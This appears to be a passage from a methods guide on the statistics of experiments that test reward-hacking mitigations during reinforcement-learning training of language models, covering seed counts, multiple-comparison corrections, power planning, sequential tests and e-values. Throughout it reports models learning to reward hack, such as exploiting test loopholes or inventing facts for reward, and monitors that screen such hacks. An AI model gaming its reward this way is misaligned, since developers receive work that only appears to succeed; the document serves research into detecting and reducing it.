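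The starting checkpoint can matter even among models that already hack. With a smaller budget that covered a fifth of passing responses, the better ordering reduced hacking to 0.1% and 0.3% in two runs from the step-80 checkpoint. In a single run from step 120, the same budget and penalty left hacking at 31%. Running three seeds from one checkpoint shows how much later training varies, but it provides only one example of a model that has learned to hack.

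Short runs add another risk, because hacking can return. In one run with a heavier penalty and a tenth of passing responses checked, the hacking rate fell to 2% by steps 16–20. Stopping at step 20 would have made the mitigation look successful, but the rate was back to 10% by steps 36–40. When the researchers continued training from there with a fresh optimizer state, the rate reached 45% within ten steps.

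The design's great advantage is that it takes much less computing time. A 40-step run took about two hours on one graphics card, compared with 8 to 12 hours for each of Wong and colleagues' 400-step runs, which used a different card. Researchers could use some of the time saved to train five baseline models until each begins to hack, then continue each one with and without the mitigation. Both continuations would start from a model that had learned to hack in its own way, so they would be much more closely matched than two runs that share only a seed. The five starting models would then be the units of replication, and the results would apply to more than one starting model.

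## Many interventions tested against one baseline

Wong and colleagues completed 670 training runs for their 2026 study, with ten seeds per condition. In one condition, a monitor with perfect labels screened every successful hack out of the training updates. Four of the ten screened runs still hacked, compared with all ten runs that had no monitor. The six clean runs among these 20 were all in the screened condition. If screening had no effect, this would happen with probability C(10, 6) / C(20, 6) = 210 / 38,760, or 0.0054, so Fisher's two-sided p-value is 0.011.

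That is fairly strong evidence if screening was the only intervention tested. But a researcher who tests enough useless interventions will eventually find one that appears to work. In four independent tests of treatments that do nothing, each with a 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19% (Wason, Stecher and Mander, 2014, *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials*). Statisticians call this probability the *family-wise error rate*, where the family is the set of comparisons considered together.

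### One result among 66

At ten runs per condition, 670 runs make 67 conditions. Suppose the researchers compared 66 of them with the remaining one, the baseline. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05 / 66 = 0.00076. This keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 0.05, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

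When all ten baseline runs hack, Fisher's test gives these p-values:

| Hacked treated runs | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.0001 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.0007 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.003 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.011 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.033 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.087 |

Two hacked runs of ten would just pass the corrected threshold. Three would not, and the four in the screened arm are well short.

The number 66 is only an illustration. The real study covered three environments with separate baselines and addressed several questions. The screening result would pass in a family of four comparisons, where the threshold would be 0.0125, but would narrowly fail in a family of five, where it would be 0.010.

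### Holm's method and the false discovery rate

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and sometimes finds more significant differences. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons. If it passes, the researcher compares the next smallest with 0.05 divided by the number remaining, and so on until one fails.

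Suppose five mitigations share a baseline in which all ten runs hacked:

| Hacked treated runs | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.0007 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.087 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 9 of 10 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

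Only the first result passes Bonferroni's threshold, but the first two pass Holm's. Holm's looser thresholds still keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. If three of the five mitigations are useless, all three are still among the remaining comparisons when Holm's method reaches the first of them, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05 / 3. The probability that any of the three p-values falls below that is at most 5%. The gain over Bonferroni is small when there are many comparisons. With 66, the second threshold is 0.00077 instead of 0.00076.

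The last column uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. This is a weaker guarantee than controlling the family-wise error rate. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold of 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of comparisons. It then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold and declares that result and all those ranked before it significant. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, note that controlling the false discovery rate is about as strict as controlling the family-wise error rate with up to three treatments but more lenient with five or more.

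Wong and colleagues applied both corrections in a side analysis of how features of the responses related to one monitor's accuracy. Of 70 correlations, 37 had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about 3.5. All 37 remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and 26 after Bonferroni's. But the researchers called the p-values approximate because the tests treated responses from the same run as independent. That can make p-values too small, and correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix it.

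### Tarone's method

With few runs, some comparisons can never be significant, so they can't produce false positives either. Tarone's method leaves them out of the correction.

Suppose a researcher tests one mitigation on ten different loopholes, with five baseline runs and five treated runs for each. Across both arms, five of the ten runs hack for three of the loopholes, four hack for another, and at most three hack for each of the other six. With five runs per arm, the smallest two-sided p-value that Fisher's test can give is 2/252, or about 0.008. This is above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.005, so the experiment could not have produced a significant result under that correction.

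Zhu and Guo (2017), in *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data*, describe Tarone's method. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the researcher counts the comparisons whose smallest possible p-value is at most 0.05 / k, and stops when the count is no more than k.

- For k = 1 the threshold is 0.05. Four comparisons could reach it, which is too many.
- For k = 2 it is 0.025. Three could reach it, which is still too many.
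- For k = 3 it is 0.017. Three could reach it, so the method stops.

The researcher then uses 0.017 as the threshold for all ten comparisons. A loophole with five hacked baseline runs and no hacked treated runs has a p-value of 0.008, which is now significant.

For an observed p-value, Zhu and Guo's own method adds up each comparison's probability of producing a p-value that small by chance, and it declares significance if the sum is at most 0.05. Zhu and Guo compared the methods on nine types of skin reaction in data adapted from a clinical trial. Bonferroni's and Holm's methods flagged none of the nine, Tarone's flagged one, and theirs flagged two.

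Under Tarone's original method, a result can be significant at a strict threshold but not at a looser one. Suppose one comparison has a p-value of 0.033 and another could not have a p-value below 0.048. At an overall threshold of 0.04, only the first could be significant, so it needs no correction and passes. At 0.05, both could be significant, so the threshold for each becomes 0.025 and the first fails. A later version avoids this flaw by accepting any result that passes at some overall threshold up to 0.05.

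Tarone's method is harder to justify when the interventions share a baseline. Its proof treats the total number of hacked runs in each comparison as fixed, but with a shared baseline, the total in one comparison gives information about the others, so the usual guarantee no longer follows. For example, if 19 of 20 runs hack in one comparison, at least nine of the ten baseline runs must have hacked, which makes a large difference more likely in every other comparison.

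Researchers can still safely exclude comparisons based on the number of runs planned. *Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions* (2014) describes this exclusion as a "Step 0" that a researcher could carry out before collecting data. For example, a comparison of three runs with three baseline runs can never be significant under Fisher's test, so a researcher can leave it out of the count of comparisons in advance.

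### When the baseline is unlucky

A shared baseline also causes false positives to occur together. Suppose 66 mitigations all do nothing, every run has a 50% chance of hacking, and each arm has ten runs. With an uncorrected Fisher's test at 0.05, each comparison has a 1.3% chance of a false positive, so the expected number is 0.84 whether or not the arms share a baseline. How those false positives are distributed is very different:

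| | Separate baselines | One shared baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false positive | 57% | 28% |
| Average number when there are any | 1.5 | 3.0 |

About 1% of the time, exactly nine of the ten shared baseline runs hack. Each useless mitigation then has a 17% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit, so about 11 of the 66 will. Molloy and colleagues describe the same pattern in medical trials, where sharing a control group lowers the family-wise error rate but makes further errors more likely once one has occurred.

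The best protection is a larger baseline arm. *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* (2019) shows that giving the control arm a larger share of the patients weakens the correlation between comparisons. Extra baseline runs also make every comparison more precise. If the plan had called for 20 unmonitored runs and all 20 had hacked, four of ten screened runs would have given a two-sided p-value of 2 × C(10, 6) / C(30, 6) = 420 / 593,775, or 0.0007. That passes even the threshold for 66 comparisons, at the cost of ten more runs. (Adding them only after seeing the first result would require a different analysis.)

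Dunnett's test is a standard way to compare many arms with one control, and it accounts for the correlation between comparisons that share that control. But it assumes normally distributed outcomes with equal variances, as *Valid test for multi-arm trials with generalized linear models under covariate-adaptive randomization* (2026) points out. Counts of hacked runs fit these assumptions poorly, especially when every baseline run hacks, because the baseline then has no variance.

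### The case against correcting

Some statisticians would report 0.011 without correcting it. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that scientists should never correct for multiple comparisons, because doing so assumes that every null hypothesis is true and makes real effects harder to find. Others make a narrower argument about trials with several treatments, which Wason and colleagues attribute to Hughes. They say that nobody would correct the results if researchers had tested each treatment in a separate trial, so testing them together to save money should not change the standard.

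Molloy and colleagues also see no need for a correction when the treatments are distinct. They note that publishing several unrelated trials in one issue of a journal also raises the chance that at least one is wrong, but nobody suggests correcting for that. They do favour a correction for several doses of the same drug, because a company could claim that the drug works if any one dose succeeded. The *New England Journal of Medicine* requires a correction for distinct treatments too.

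The distinction between doses and treatments also applies to reward hacking. Wong and colleagues tried penalties at half, equal to and double the reward for a correct solution, which are much like three doses. A claim that "penalties reduce hacking" based on whichever weight worked best would need a correction. Screening with perfect labels is a separate test of what an ideal monitor could achieve, and an uncorrected p-value of 0.011 is reasonable evidence for a claim about screening alone. It would not be if the researcher had picked screening out of 66 arms because its result was striking.

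A useful rule is to correct for all the comparisons that could have supported the same claim. Researchers should list these comparisons before training and report results for every arm, including uncorrected p-values, so that readers who would group the comparisons differently can apply their own correction. For exploratory work, Wason and colleagues consider a strict correction unnecessary because later trials will test any promising result, but they still want researchers to report the family-wise error rate.

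### The best arm needs fresh seeds

A correction limits false positives, but picking the best result still exaggerates the mitigation's effect. Suppose five mitigations are equally good, each with a true hacking rate of 40%. With ten runs per arm, the lowest observed rate among the five will average 23%. With three runs per arm, it will average 10%. The researcher would overstate how much hacking the winning mitigation prevents and wrongly conclude that it is better than the other four.

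Useless mitigations can also look effective by chance. If 66 of them leave the hacking rate at 80% and each is tested in ten runs, the probability that at least one has four or fewer hacked runs is 34%.

Reinforcement learning researchers face the same problem when they choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a simulation that used 250 runs per setting to find the best setting for each task, then repeatedly chose a setting from small samples of those runs. The chosen setting was often worse than the best one, particularly with samples of ten or fewer runs. The bias also grows with the number of settings tried. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises against reporting the best setting's performance at all.

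Choosing the best run is just as misleading. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports one set of 16 runs in which the best raised accuracy from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 percentage points.

The solution is to choose the arm with one set of seeds and estimate its effect with another. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) recommend this separation in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* because settings can overfit the seeds used to tune them. When testing a mitigation, the researcher should also train new baseline runs. If the original baseline runs hacked unusually often, reusing them would exaggerate the mitigation's effect again. Analyzing only the new runs involves a single comparison, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, however many arms the researcher tried before.

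Wong and colleagues also tested their preferred designs in two new environments, again with ten seeds each. In the medical chat task, the improved designs lowered the hacking rate by 22 to 23 points compared with no monitor. In a biography-writing task, where the model could earn more reward by inventing facts, the design with a language-model judge lowered it by 86 points, but the design with a probe lowered it by only 9. A test in a new environment shows whether a design generalises, but a failure there is harder to interpret than a failure with fresh seeds in the original environment, because both the environment and the seeds have changed.

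### Runs that collapse

How to count unusual runs can matter as much as which test to use. Wong and colleagues count the 12 collapsed runs as hacked. These runs were concentrated in a few arms. With a double-weight penalty that rose with the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed.

Suppose that in such an arm two runs hack, four collapse and four stay clean, while all ten baseline runs hack. The p-value depends on what the researcher does with the four collapsed runs:

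| Treatment of collapsed runs | Hacked treated runs | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Count as not hacked | 2 of 10 | 0.0007 |
| Leave out | 2 of 6 | 0.016 |
| Count as hacked | 6 of 10 | 0.087 |

Leaving out the collapsed runs is the hardest choice to defend, because the mitigation may have caused the collapses, in which case the remaining six runs are no longer a random sample to compare with the baseline. Counting collapsed runs as not hacked makes a mitigation look effective when it has ruined the model. Counting them as hacked mixes reward hacking with other training failures, and one of the 12 collapses occurred with the loophole closed, when the model had nothing to exploit. A report should therefore give the numbers of hacked, collapsed and clean runs separately, and the plan should specify how the main test will group them.

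### Testing performance as well

A model can also fail to learn without collapsing. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the best run with a learned overseer never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The original mitigation, which had a perfect overseer, also eliminated hacking, and its rate of intended behavior was 99.9%. The two mitigations would look equally good if compared only on hacking rates.

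A mitigation should be tested both for whether it reduces hacking and for whether it preserves performance. Baseline models that learned to hack instead of program set too low a standard for performance, so the performance test should compare the mitigated models with models trained with the loophole closed.

A small experiment can easily miss a large drop in performance, so finding "no significant drop" is not enough. The researcher should instead run a *non-inferiority test*, which means deciding in advance how much loss is acceptable and checking that the data rule out a larger one. Suppose the acceptable loss is 3 percentage points, each arm has ten runs, and performance varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the difference is 2 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or 0.9 points. If the treated models score 1.2 points lower on average, the one-sided 95% limit on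 the loss is 1.2 + 1.73 × 0.9, or about 2.8 points, so the mitigation passes. With three runs per arm and the same averages and standard deviation, the limit would be 4.7 points, and the mitigation would fail.

If a mitigation must pass both tests to count as a success, the tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. If the mitigation actually falls short on either criterion, a false claim of success requires a false positive on that test, which happens at most 5% of the time. A correction would be necessary if passing either test were enough. Requiring both lowers power. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a good mitigation and the two are independent, the chance of passing both is 64%.

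## Planning how many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a team wants to test a new mitigation in an environment where 60% of runs hack without it, the rate Wong and colleagues saw on easy problems. The team will count hacked runs and apply a two-sided Fisher's exact test at the 0.05 level. The number of runs it needs depends on the smallest reduction it wants to detect and how often it can accept missing a reduction of that size. A common target is 80% power, which means missing such a reduction one time in five.

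### Adding up the power

You can find the power of a design by listing every result that would be significant, working out how likely each one is under the assumed hacking rates, and adding up the probabilities.

With five runs per arm, a reduction is significant only if the numbers of baseline and treated runs that hack are 4–0, 5–0 or 5–1, respectively. At a true baseline rate of 60%, exactly four of the five baseline runs hack with probability 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259, and all five hack with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078. If the mitigation prevents all hacking, the treated count is always zero, so the power is 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.337.

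If 10% of treated runs still hack, the probability that none of the five hacks is 0.9⁵ = 0.590, and the probability that exactly one does is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.328. If no treated run hacks, the test detects a difference when four or five baseline runs hack, which has probability 0.337. If one treated run hacks, all five baseline runs must hack, which has probability 0.078. The power to detect this large reduction is therefore 0.337 × 0.590 + 0.078 × 0.328 = 0.224, or 22%. If the mitigation only halved the rate, from 60% to 30%, five runs per arm would detect the reduction about 8% of the time.

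With ten runs per arm and a treated rate of 10%, the sum has more terms:

| Hacked treated runs | Probability | Hacked baseline runs needed | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.349 | 5 or more | 0.834 | 0.291 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 7 or more | 0.382 | 0.148 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 8 or more | 0.167 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 9 or more | 0.046 | 0.003 |

The products add up to 0.474, and the remaining cases contribute less than 0.0001, so the power is 47%. Against a mitigation that prevents all hacking, only the first row applies, and the power is 83%. (Boschloo's test would raise the 47% to 66%, but with five runs per arm it would change nothing.)

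### From power to a number of runs

A formula gives a good first guess at the number of runs per arm. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two true hacking rates and r their average. For 80% power in a two-sided test at 0.05,

n = [1.96 × √(2r(1 − r)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power, since 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Fisher's test needs more runs than this because its possible p-values are so far apart. A standard correction allows for that:

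n′ = (n / 4) × [1 + √(1 + 4 / (n(p₁ − p₂)))]²

For 60% against 10%, n is 13.0 and n′ is 16.8, so the team needs 17 runs per arm. Adding up the exact probabilities gives 79% power with 16 per arm and 83% with 17, so the formula works well here. For 60% against 30%, n is 42.0 and n′ is 48.4, so the team needs 49 runs per arm.

Each run in Wong and colleagues' study took 8 to 12 hours on one H200, which gives these prices:

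| Runs per arm | Power, 60% against 10% | Total runs | H200 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 10 | 80–120 |
| 10 | 47% | 20 | 160–240 |
| 17 | 83% | 34 | 272–408 |
| 49 | over 99% | 98 | 784–1,176 |

If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, 34 runs cost roughly $800 to $1,200, and the 98 runs that give 80% power to detect a difference between 60% and 30% cost roughly $2,400 to $3,500. Monitors can add to the cost. A funding request on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, lists $7,909 in computing costs for the 2025 LeetCode benchmark, made up of $7,025 for renting GPUs and $884 for calls to the language model that judged responses.

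Reinforcement learning researchers have studied how many seeds a comparison needs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, noted that every deep reinforcement learning paper in Henderson and colleagues' review used five seeds or fewer. In their 2019 comparison of statistical tests, Colas and colleagues found that reaching 80% power took more than 50 seeds when the true difference was half a standard deviation, close to 20 when it was one, and a little over 10 when it was two. *AdaStop* (2023) replaced fixed numbers of seeds with a test that determines during the experiment how many more times to run each algorithm. This advice is for comparing average scores and does not carry over directly to counts of hacked runs, because a yes-or-no outcome usually contains less information than a score.

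### Planning for onset steps

The power of a log-rank test depends on the number of onsets rather than the number of runs. The effect size is the *hazard ratio*, which is the probability that a treated run that is still clean starts hacking at the next step, divided by the same probability for a baseline run that is still clean.

ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *The Safe Logrank Test*, give an approximation due to Schoenfeld for where the log-rank Z will be centred. With arms of equal size and d onsets in total, it is

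average Z ≈ ln(hazard ratio) × √d / 2

For 80% power, this average must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 away from zero. Solving for d gives

d = 4 × 2.80² / ln(hazard ratio)²

A hazard ratio of 0.25 requires 16.3 onsets, so 17 after rounding up. A hazard ratio of 0.5 requires about 65.

The formula is only approximate for an experiment this small. Ter Schure and colleagues warn that it depends on a hazard ratio close to 1 and on large arms whose relative sizes barely change as runs drop out, and neither condition holds here. With equal numbers of runs at risk and a hazard ratio of 0.25, the next onset is in the treated arm with probability 0.2, compared with 0.5 if the mitigation had no effect. This shifts the average Z by 0.60 × √d, but the formula assumes 0.69 × √d. Correcting this alone raises the requirement from 17 onsets to 22.

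The required number of onsets also has to be converted into a number of runs. If 60% of baseline runs hack by step 400, a hazard ratio of 0.25 means that 1 − 0.4^0.25, or 20%, of treated runs do. On average, 40% of runs then have an onset, so 22 onsets require about 55 runs, or 28 per arm. Fisher's test also needs about 28 per arm to compare these two rates, so recording the onset steps saves almost no runs. It saves many only if nearly every run eventually hacks, because 22 onsets then require about 22 runs.

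A simulation is safer than either formula. The team can draw onset steps for both arms under its assumptions, apply the exact log-rank test, and repeat this a few thousand times to see how often the result is significant.

### Getting more power from the same budget

A comparison needs fewer runs when the baseline hacks more often. Cutting the hacking rate from 60% to 10% prevents five of every six hacked runs. If every baseline run hacked, the same mitigation would leave a treated rate of 17%, and five runs per arm would give 80% power instead of 22%. With a baseline rate of 10%, detecting even a perfect mitigation with 80% power would take 78 runs per arm.

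The team could get a 100% baseline by switching to Wong and colleagues' hard problems, but the result would then apply to training in which the model can earn little reward honestly. A mitigation that fails there might be good enough in milder conditions, and one that depends on honest attempts earning reward might look worse than it is.

A design with ten runs per arm has 47% power to detect a drop in the hacking rate from 60% to 10%. Adding ten baseline runs raises the power to 69%, while splitting the same 30 runs equally would raise it to 74%. Adding only baseline runs therefore makes sense when several mitigations share the baseline or when treated runs cost more, for example because a language model judges every response. The extra runs are as comparable as the original baseline runs if the team trains them all alongside the treated runs. Reusing old baseline runs costs even less, but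 they are less comparable.

**Longer runs.** Some clean baseline runs might hack if training continued, which would raise the baseline rate. But doubling the length roughly doubles the compute per run, so the same budget would cover five runs per arm instead of ten. If the baseline rate rose to 80% and the treated rate stayed at 10%, power would be 54%, slightly better than the original 47%. If the treated rate also rose, to 20%, power would be 38%. If neither rate changed, power would be 22%. Wong and colleagues saw no change when they extended their easy-problem runs. The best length is usually the length of the training the team cares about, since hacking that would start only after that point is irrelevant.

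**Smaller models and faster environments.** A smaller model makes each run cheaper, so the team can train more of them. Wong and colleagues kept costs down by using a small model with its reasoning switched off and training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. They caution that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways. Runs can also be shorter, and therefore cheaper, in an environment where hacking appears early. Their biography-writing runs lasted only 200 steps for this reason. Both choices improve the statistics but make the experiment less like the training that developers want to protect. A sensible compromise is to run the main comparison on a small model and repeat the most important arm a few times on a larger one, without expecting the repeats to be statistically significant by themselves.

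### Why three pilot runs are a poor guide

All these calculations start from a baseline rate of 60%, which the team has to get from somewhere. A natural idea is to train three baseline runs first. But if the true rate is 60%, three runs can easily suggest something else:

| Hacked pilot runs | Probability | Apparent rate | Runs per arm the team would plan | Actual power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 6% | 0% | none, since nothing hacks | – |
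| 1 of 3 | 29% | 33% | 56 | over 99% |
| 2 of 3 | 43% | 67% | 14 | 74% |
| 3 of 3 | 22% | 100% | 5 | 22% |

The planned numbers assume a treated rate of 10%. More than a third of the time, the pilot would lead the team either to give up or to plan more than three times as many runs as it needs. In another fifth of cases, the team would expect five runs per arm to give 92% power when they would actually give 22%.

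Baas and colleagues point out that the control group's rate is typically uncertain before a medical trial too, and that a test designed around one assumed pair of rates may lose power if the assumption is wrong. They prefer to average power over many possible rates. The team can do this with a few plausible baseline rates. With 17 runs per arm and a treated rate of 10%, power is 39% if the baseline rate is 40%, 83% if it is 60%, and 99% if it is 80%. If the three baseline rates seem equally likely, average power is 74%, which is lower than the 83% from assuming a 60% baseline.

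Published runs of the same recipe are a better guide than three new ones, because there are usually more of them. A short pilot is still worth doing to check that the loophole works and that the criterion for a hacked run makes sense, and to measure how long a run takes.

### Adding seeds until the result is significant

Suppose the team trains five runs per arm and gets three hacked runs in one arm and none in the other, with p = 0.167. Adding a few seeds and retesting until p falls below 0.05 would raise the false positive rate. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021) cites a survey in which more than 55% of psychologists admitted to adding data until the results looked good.

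If a team keeps adding runs until the result is significant, each new test is another opportunity for a significant result to arise by chance. The team publishes a lucky result at five runs per arm, even if the next five runs would have reversed it, but responds to an unlucky result by adding more runs.

Testing partway through an experiment and stopping if the result is significant raises the false positive rate. In an exact calculation for a useless mitigation, with a 50% chance of hacking in every run, a single Boschloo's test at ten runs per arm gives a false positive 4.22% of the time. If the team also tests at five runs per arm, that first test gives a false positive 2.15% of the time. Both tests would give one in 0.86% of experiments, so the total is 2.15 + 4.22 − 0.86 = 5.51%, which is over the 5% limit. The rate keeps rising with more tests. For a normally distributed outcome, testing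 after each of five equal batches gives a false positive in about 14% of experiments, and testing after each of ten gives one in about 19%. With no limit on the number of runs, p is certain to fall below 0.05 eventually.

Turner and colleagues confirmed in simulations that Fisher's test also loses its guarantee when researchers use it this way. They discuss the SWEPIS trial, which compared inducing labour at 41 weeks of pregnancy with waiting until 42. The researchers stopped early after six stillbirths among 1,379 women in the later group and none among 1,381 in the earlier one. Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.015, but that figure assumes the researchers had fixed the group sizes in advance. Because they stopped early instead, the p-value can't measure how strong the evidence for stopping was, though the decision may well have been right.

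### Planned interim looks

The team can test more than once if it plans the tests in advance and divides the permitted 5% false-positive rate among them. For example, it could test at five runs per arm with a threshold of 0.01 and at ten with a threshold of 0.04. The probability of a false positive in at least one of the tests is then at most 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

The stricter final threshold doesn't reduce this plan's power, because with ten runs per arm, every result with a Fisher p-value below 0.05 also has one below 0.04. However, the experiment can end early only if all five runs in one arm show reward hacking and none in the other do.

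A less strict plan uses Fisher's test at 0.05 at both looks. This keeps the overall false positive rate below 5% only because the test is so conservative at these sample sizes. If the mitigation does nothing, the first look gives a false positive at most 2.15% of the time and the second at most 1.28%, whatever the hacking rate, so the total is at most 3.4%. For hacking rates of 60% against 10%, power rises from 47% to 51%, and the average number of runs falls from 20 to 17.8. The 3.4% limit covers only these two planned looks. It no longer applies if a team gets p = 0.057 at ten runs per arm and decides to train five more.

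Medical researchers call such plans *group sequential designs*. A more flexible version, *alpha-spending*, lets them decide during the trial when to look at the data, but they must still fix the trial's maximum size in advance. Ter Schure and colleagues note that if a trial reaches that maximum with a promising but non-significant result, researchers can't extend it without losing control of the error rate.

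Checking the results after every pair of runs saves more runs. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that does this for robots, where each trial is slow and researchers can often run only 10 to 60. The user fixes the error rate and the maximum number of trials. After each pair, the number of successes on each side determines whether to pick a winner or run another pair. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, the test ends without a winner. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods. The same test would work for training runs that are classed as hacked or clean, since that is a yes-or-no outcome like a robot's success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to finer measures, such as how far a robot got through its task, which would suit environments where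 runs can't be sorted cleanly into hacked and not hacked.

### E-values for two hacking rates

With an *e-value*, the team can stop or add runs whenever it likes, with no maximum number of runs. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, describes the e-value as the wealth of someone who starts with 1 unit and bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null hypothesis is true. If the mitigation does nothing, the probability that this wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, because otherwise the bettor could profit on average by stopping at 20. The team can therefore declare an effect as soon as the e-value reaches 20 and keep its false-positive rate at or below 5%.

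Turner and colleagues give a simple way to calculate an e-value for two proportions. The team trains the runs in pairs, one from each arm. Before starting, it guesses both rates, say 60% for the baseline arm and 10% for the treated arm. The average of the guesses, 35%, stands in for the null hypothesis. Each pair then multiplies the e-value by the probability of its outcome under the two guesses, divided by its probability if both rates were 35%:

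| Baseline run | Treated run | Calculation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| hacked | clean | (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.35 × 0.65) | 2.37 |
| clean | clean | (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.65 × 0.65) | 0.85 |
| hacked | hacked | (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.35 × 0.35) | 0.49 |
| clean | hacked | (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.65 × 0.35) | 0.18 |

If three of five baseline runs hack and none of the five treated runs do, then only the baseline run hacked in three pairs, and neither run hacked in the other two. The e-value is 2.37³ × 0.85² = 9.7, which is not high enough to report a reduction. The team may now train a sixth pair, even though it hadn't planned to. If only the baseline run hacks in that pair, the e-value rises to 23.0, and the team can stop and report that the mitigation reduces hacking.

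This test is one-sided because every guess is a bet on a reduction. A two-sided version averages the e-value with one from mirror-image bets on an increase. Six pairs would then give an e-value of 11.5 instead of 23.0, and a seventh favourable pair would raise it to 27.4.

Wrong guesses make the e-value grow more slowly, but they do not affect the false-positive guarantee. The team may revise its guesses between pairs, as long as it sets them before seeing the next pair's results. It must calculate the e-value only from complete pairs. If the guesses of 60% and 10% are right, the one-sided e-value takes a little over ten pairs on average to reach 20, though by chance it can take much longer.

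Turner and colleagues compared their e-values with Fisher's test in simulations at 80% power. When the rates had to be estimated from the data, the e-value test needed about as many observations on average as a planned Fisher's test, but the maximum to plan for was larger. Ordinary confidence intervals are also unreliable after an early stop. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (2022) provides intervals for the difference between two rates that remain valid whenever the experiment ends.

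*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that e-values and planned adaptive designs are formally equivalent. Planned designs are meant to use the whole permitted error rate, while e-values leave some of it unused in exchange for flexibility. A team with a fixed budget of 20 or 30 runs will usually do better with planned looks at the data. E-values are more useful when the budget might grow or another group might continue the experiment, because anyone can multiply the old e-value by the one from the new runs.

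### An anytime-valid log-rank test

ter Schure and colleagues apply the same idea to onset steps. The team chooses a hazard ratio to bet on, such as 0.25. At each onset, the e-value is multiplied by the probability that this arm would have the next onset under that hazard ratio, divided by its probability if the mitigation did nothing. For an onset in the baseline arm, with B clean baseline runs and T clean treated runs just beforehand, the multiplier is

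(B + T) / (B + 0.25 × T)

Suppose each arm has five runs, and three baseline runs start reward hacking while no treated runs do. The multipliers are 10/6.25 = 1.60, 9/5.25 = 1.71 and 8/4.25 = 1.88, and their product, the e-value, is 5.2. This is far below 20, whereas the usual normal approximation to the log-rank test gave the same result a misleading p-value of 0.049.

The team could then train a second batch of five runs per arm. If it gave the same result, the combined e-value would be 5.16² = 26.7, enough to declare a reduction in a one-sided test. The team can also check the e-value during training and end the experiment as soon as it reaches 20, which saves the remaining training steps. The basic test is exact even when the arms are small or unequal. The paper also includes a version based on a normal approximation, but advises against it for unequal arms and for hazard ratios below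 0.5 or above 2.

### Does a Bayesian need a stopping rule?

Many Bayesians consider these precautions unnecessary, because a posterior does not depend on why the experiment stopped. If the prior correctly describes how often mitigations work and how well, the mitigation reduces hacking in 97% of the cases where a team stops and reports a 97% probability.

Critics reply that this holds only on average over the prior, not for every possible hacking rate. Suppose each arm has five runs, both true rates are 50%, and the Bayes factor uses independent uniform priors. Its average over the 36 possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is (11/36) × (4,884/1,024) = 1.46, whereas a fair bet would average at most 1. If the common rate is instead drawn uniformly from 0% to 100%, as the prior assumes, the average is exactly 1. Treating a Bayes factor of 20 as a guarantee against false positives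 therefore relies on the prior for the common rate.

Turner and colleagues found that, in a standard family of Bayes factors, none of the variants that apply to this kind of experiment is an e-value. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* likewise concludes from recent work that Bayes factors are unaffected by stopping rules only when the prior and the hypotheses meet specific conditions.

A prior that gives exact equality zero probability is more likely to mislead a team that keeps adding runs. If the mitigation does nothing, the posterior probability of a reduction will eventually rise above 97% or fall below 3%. This matters because some mitigations may have no effect at all, though a Bayesian can argue that exact equality never happens.

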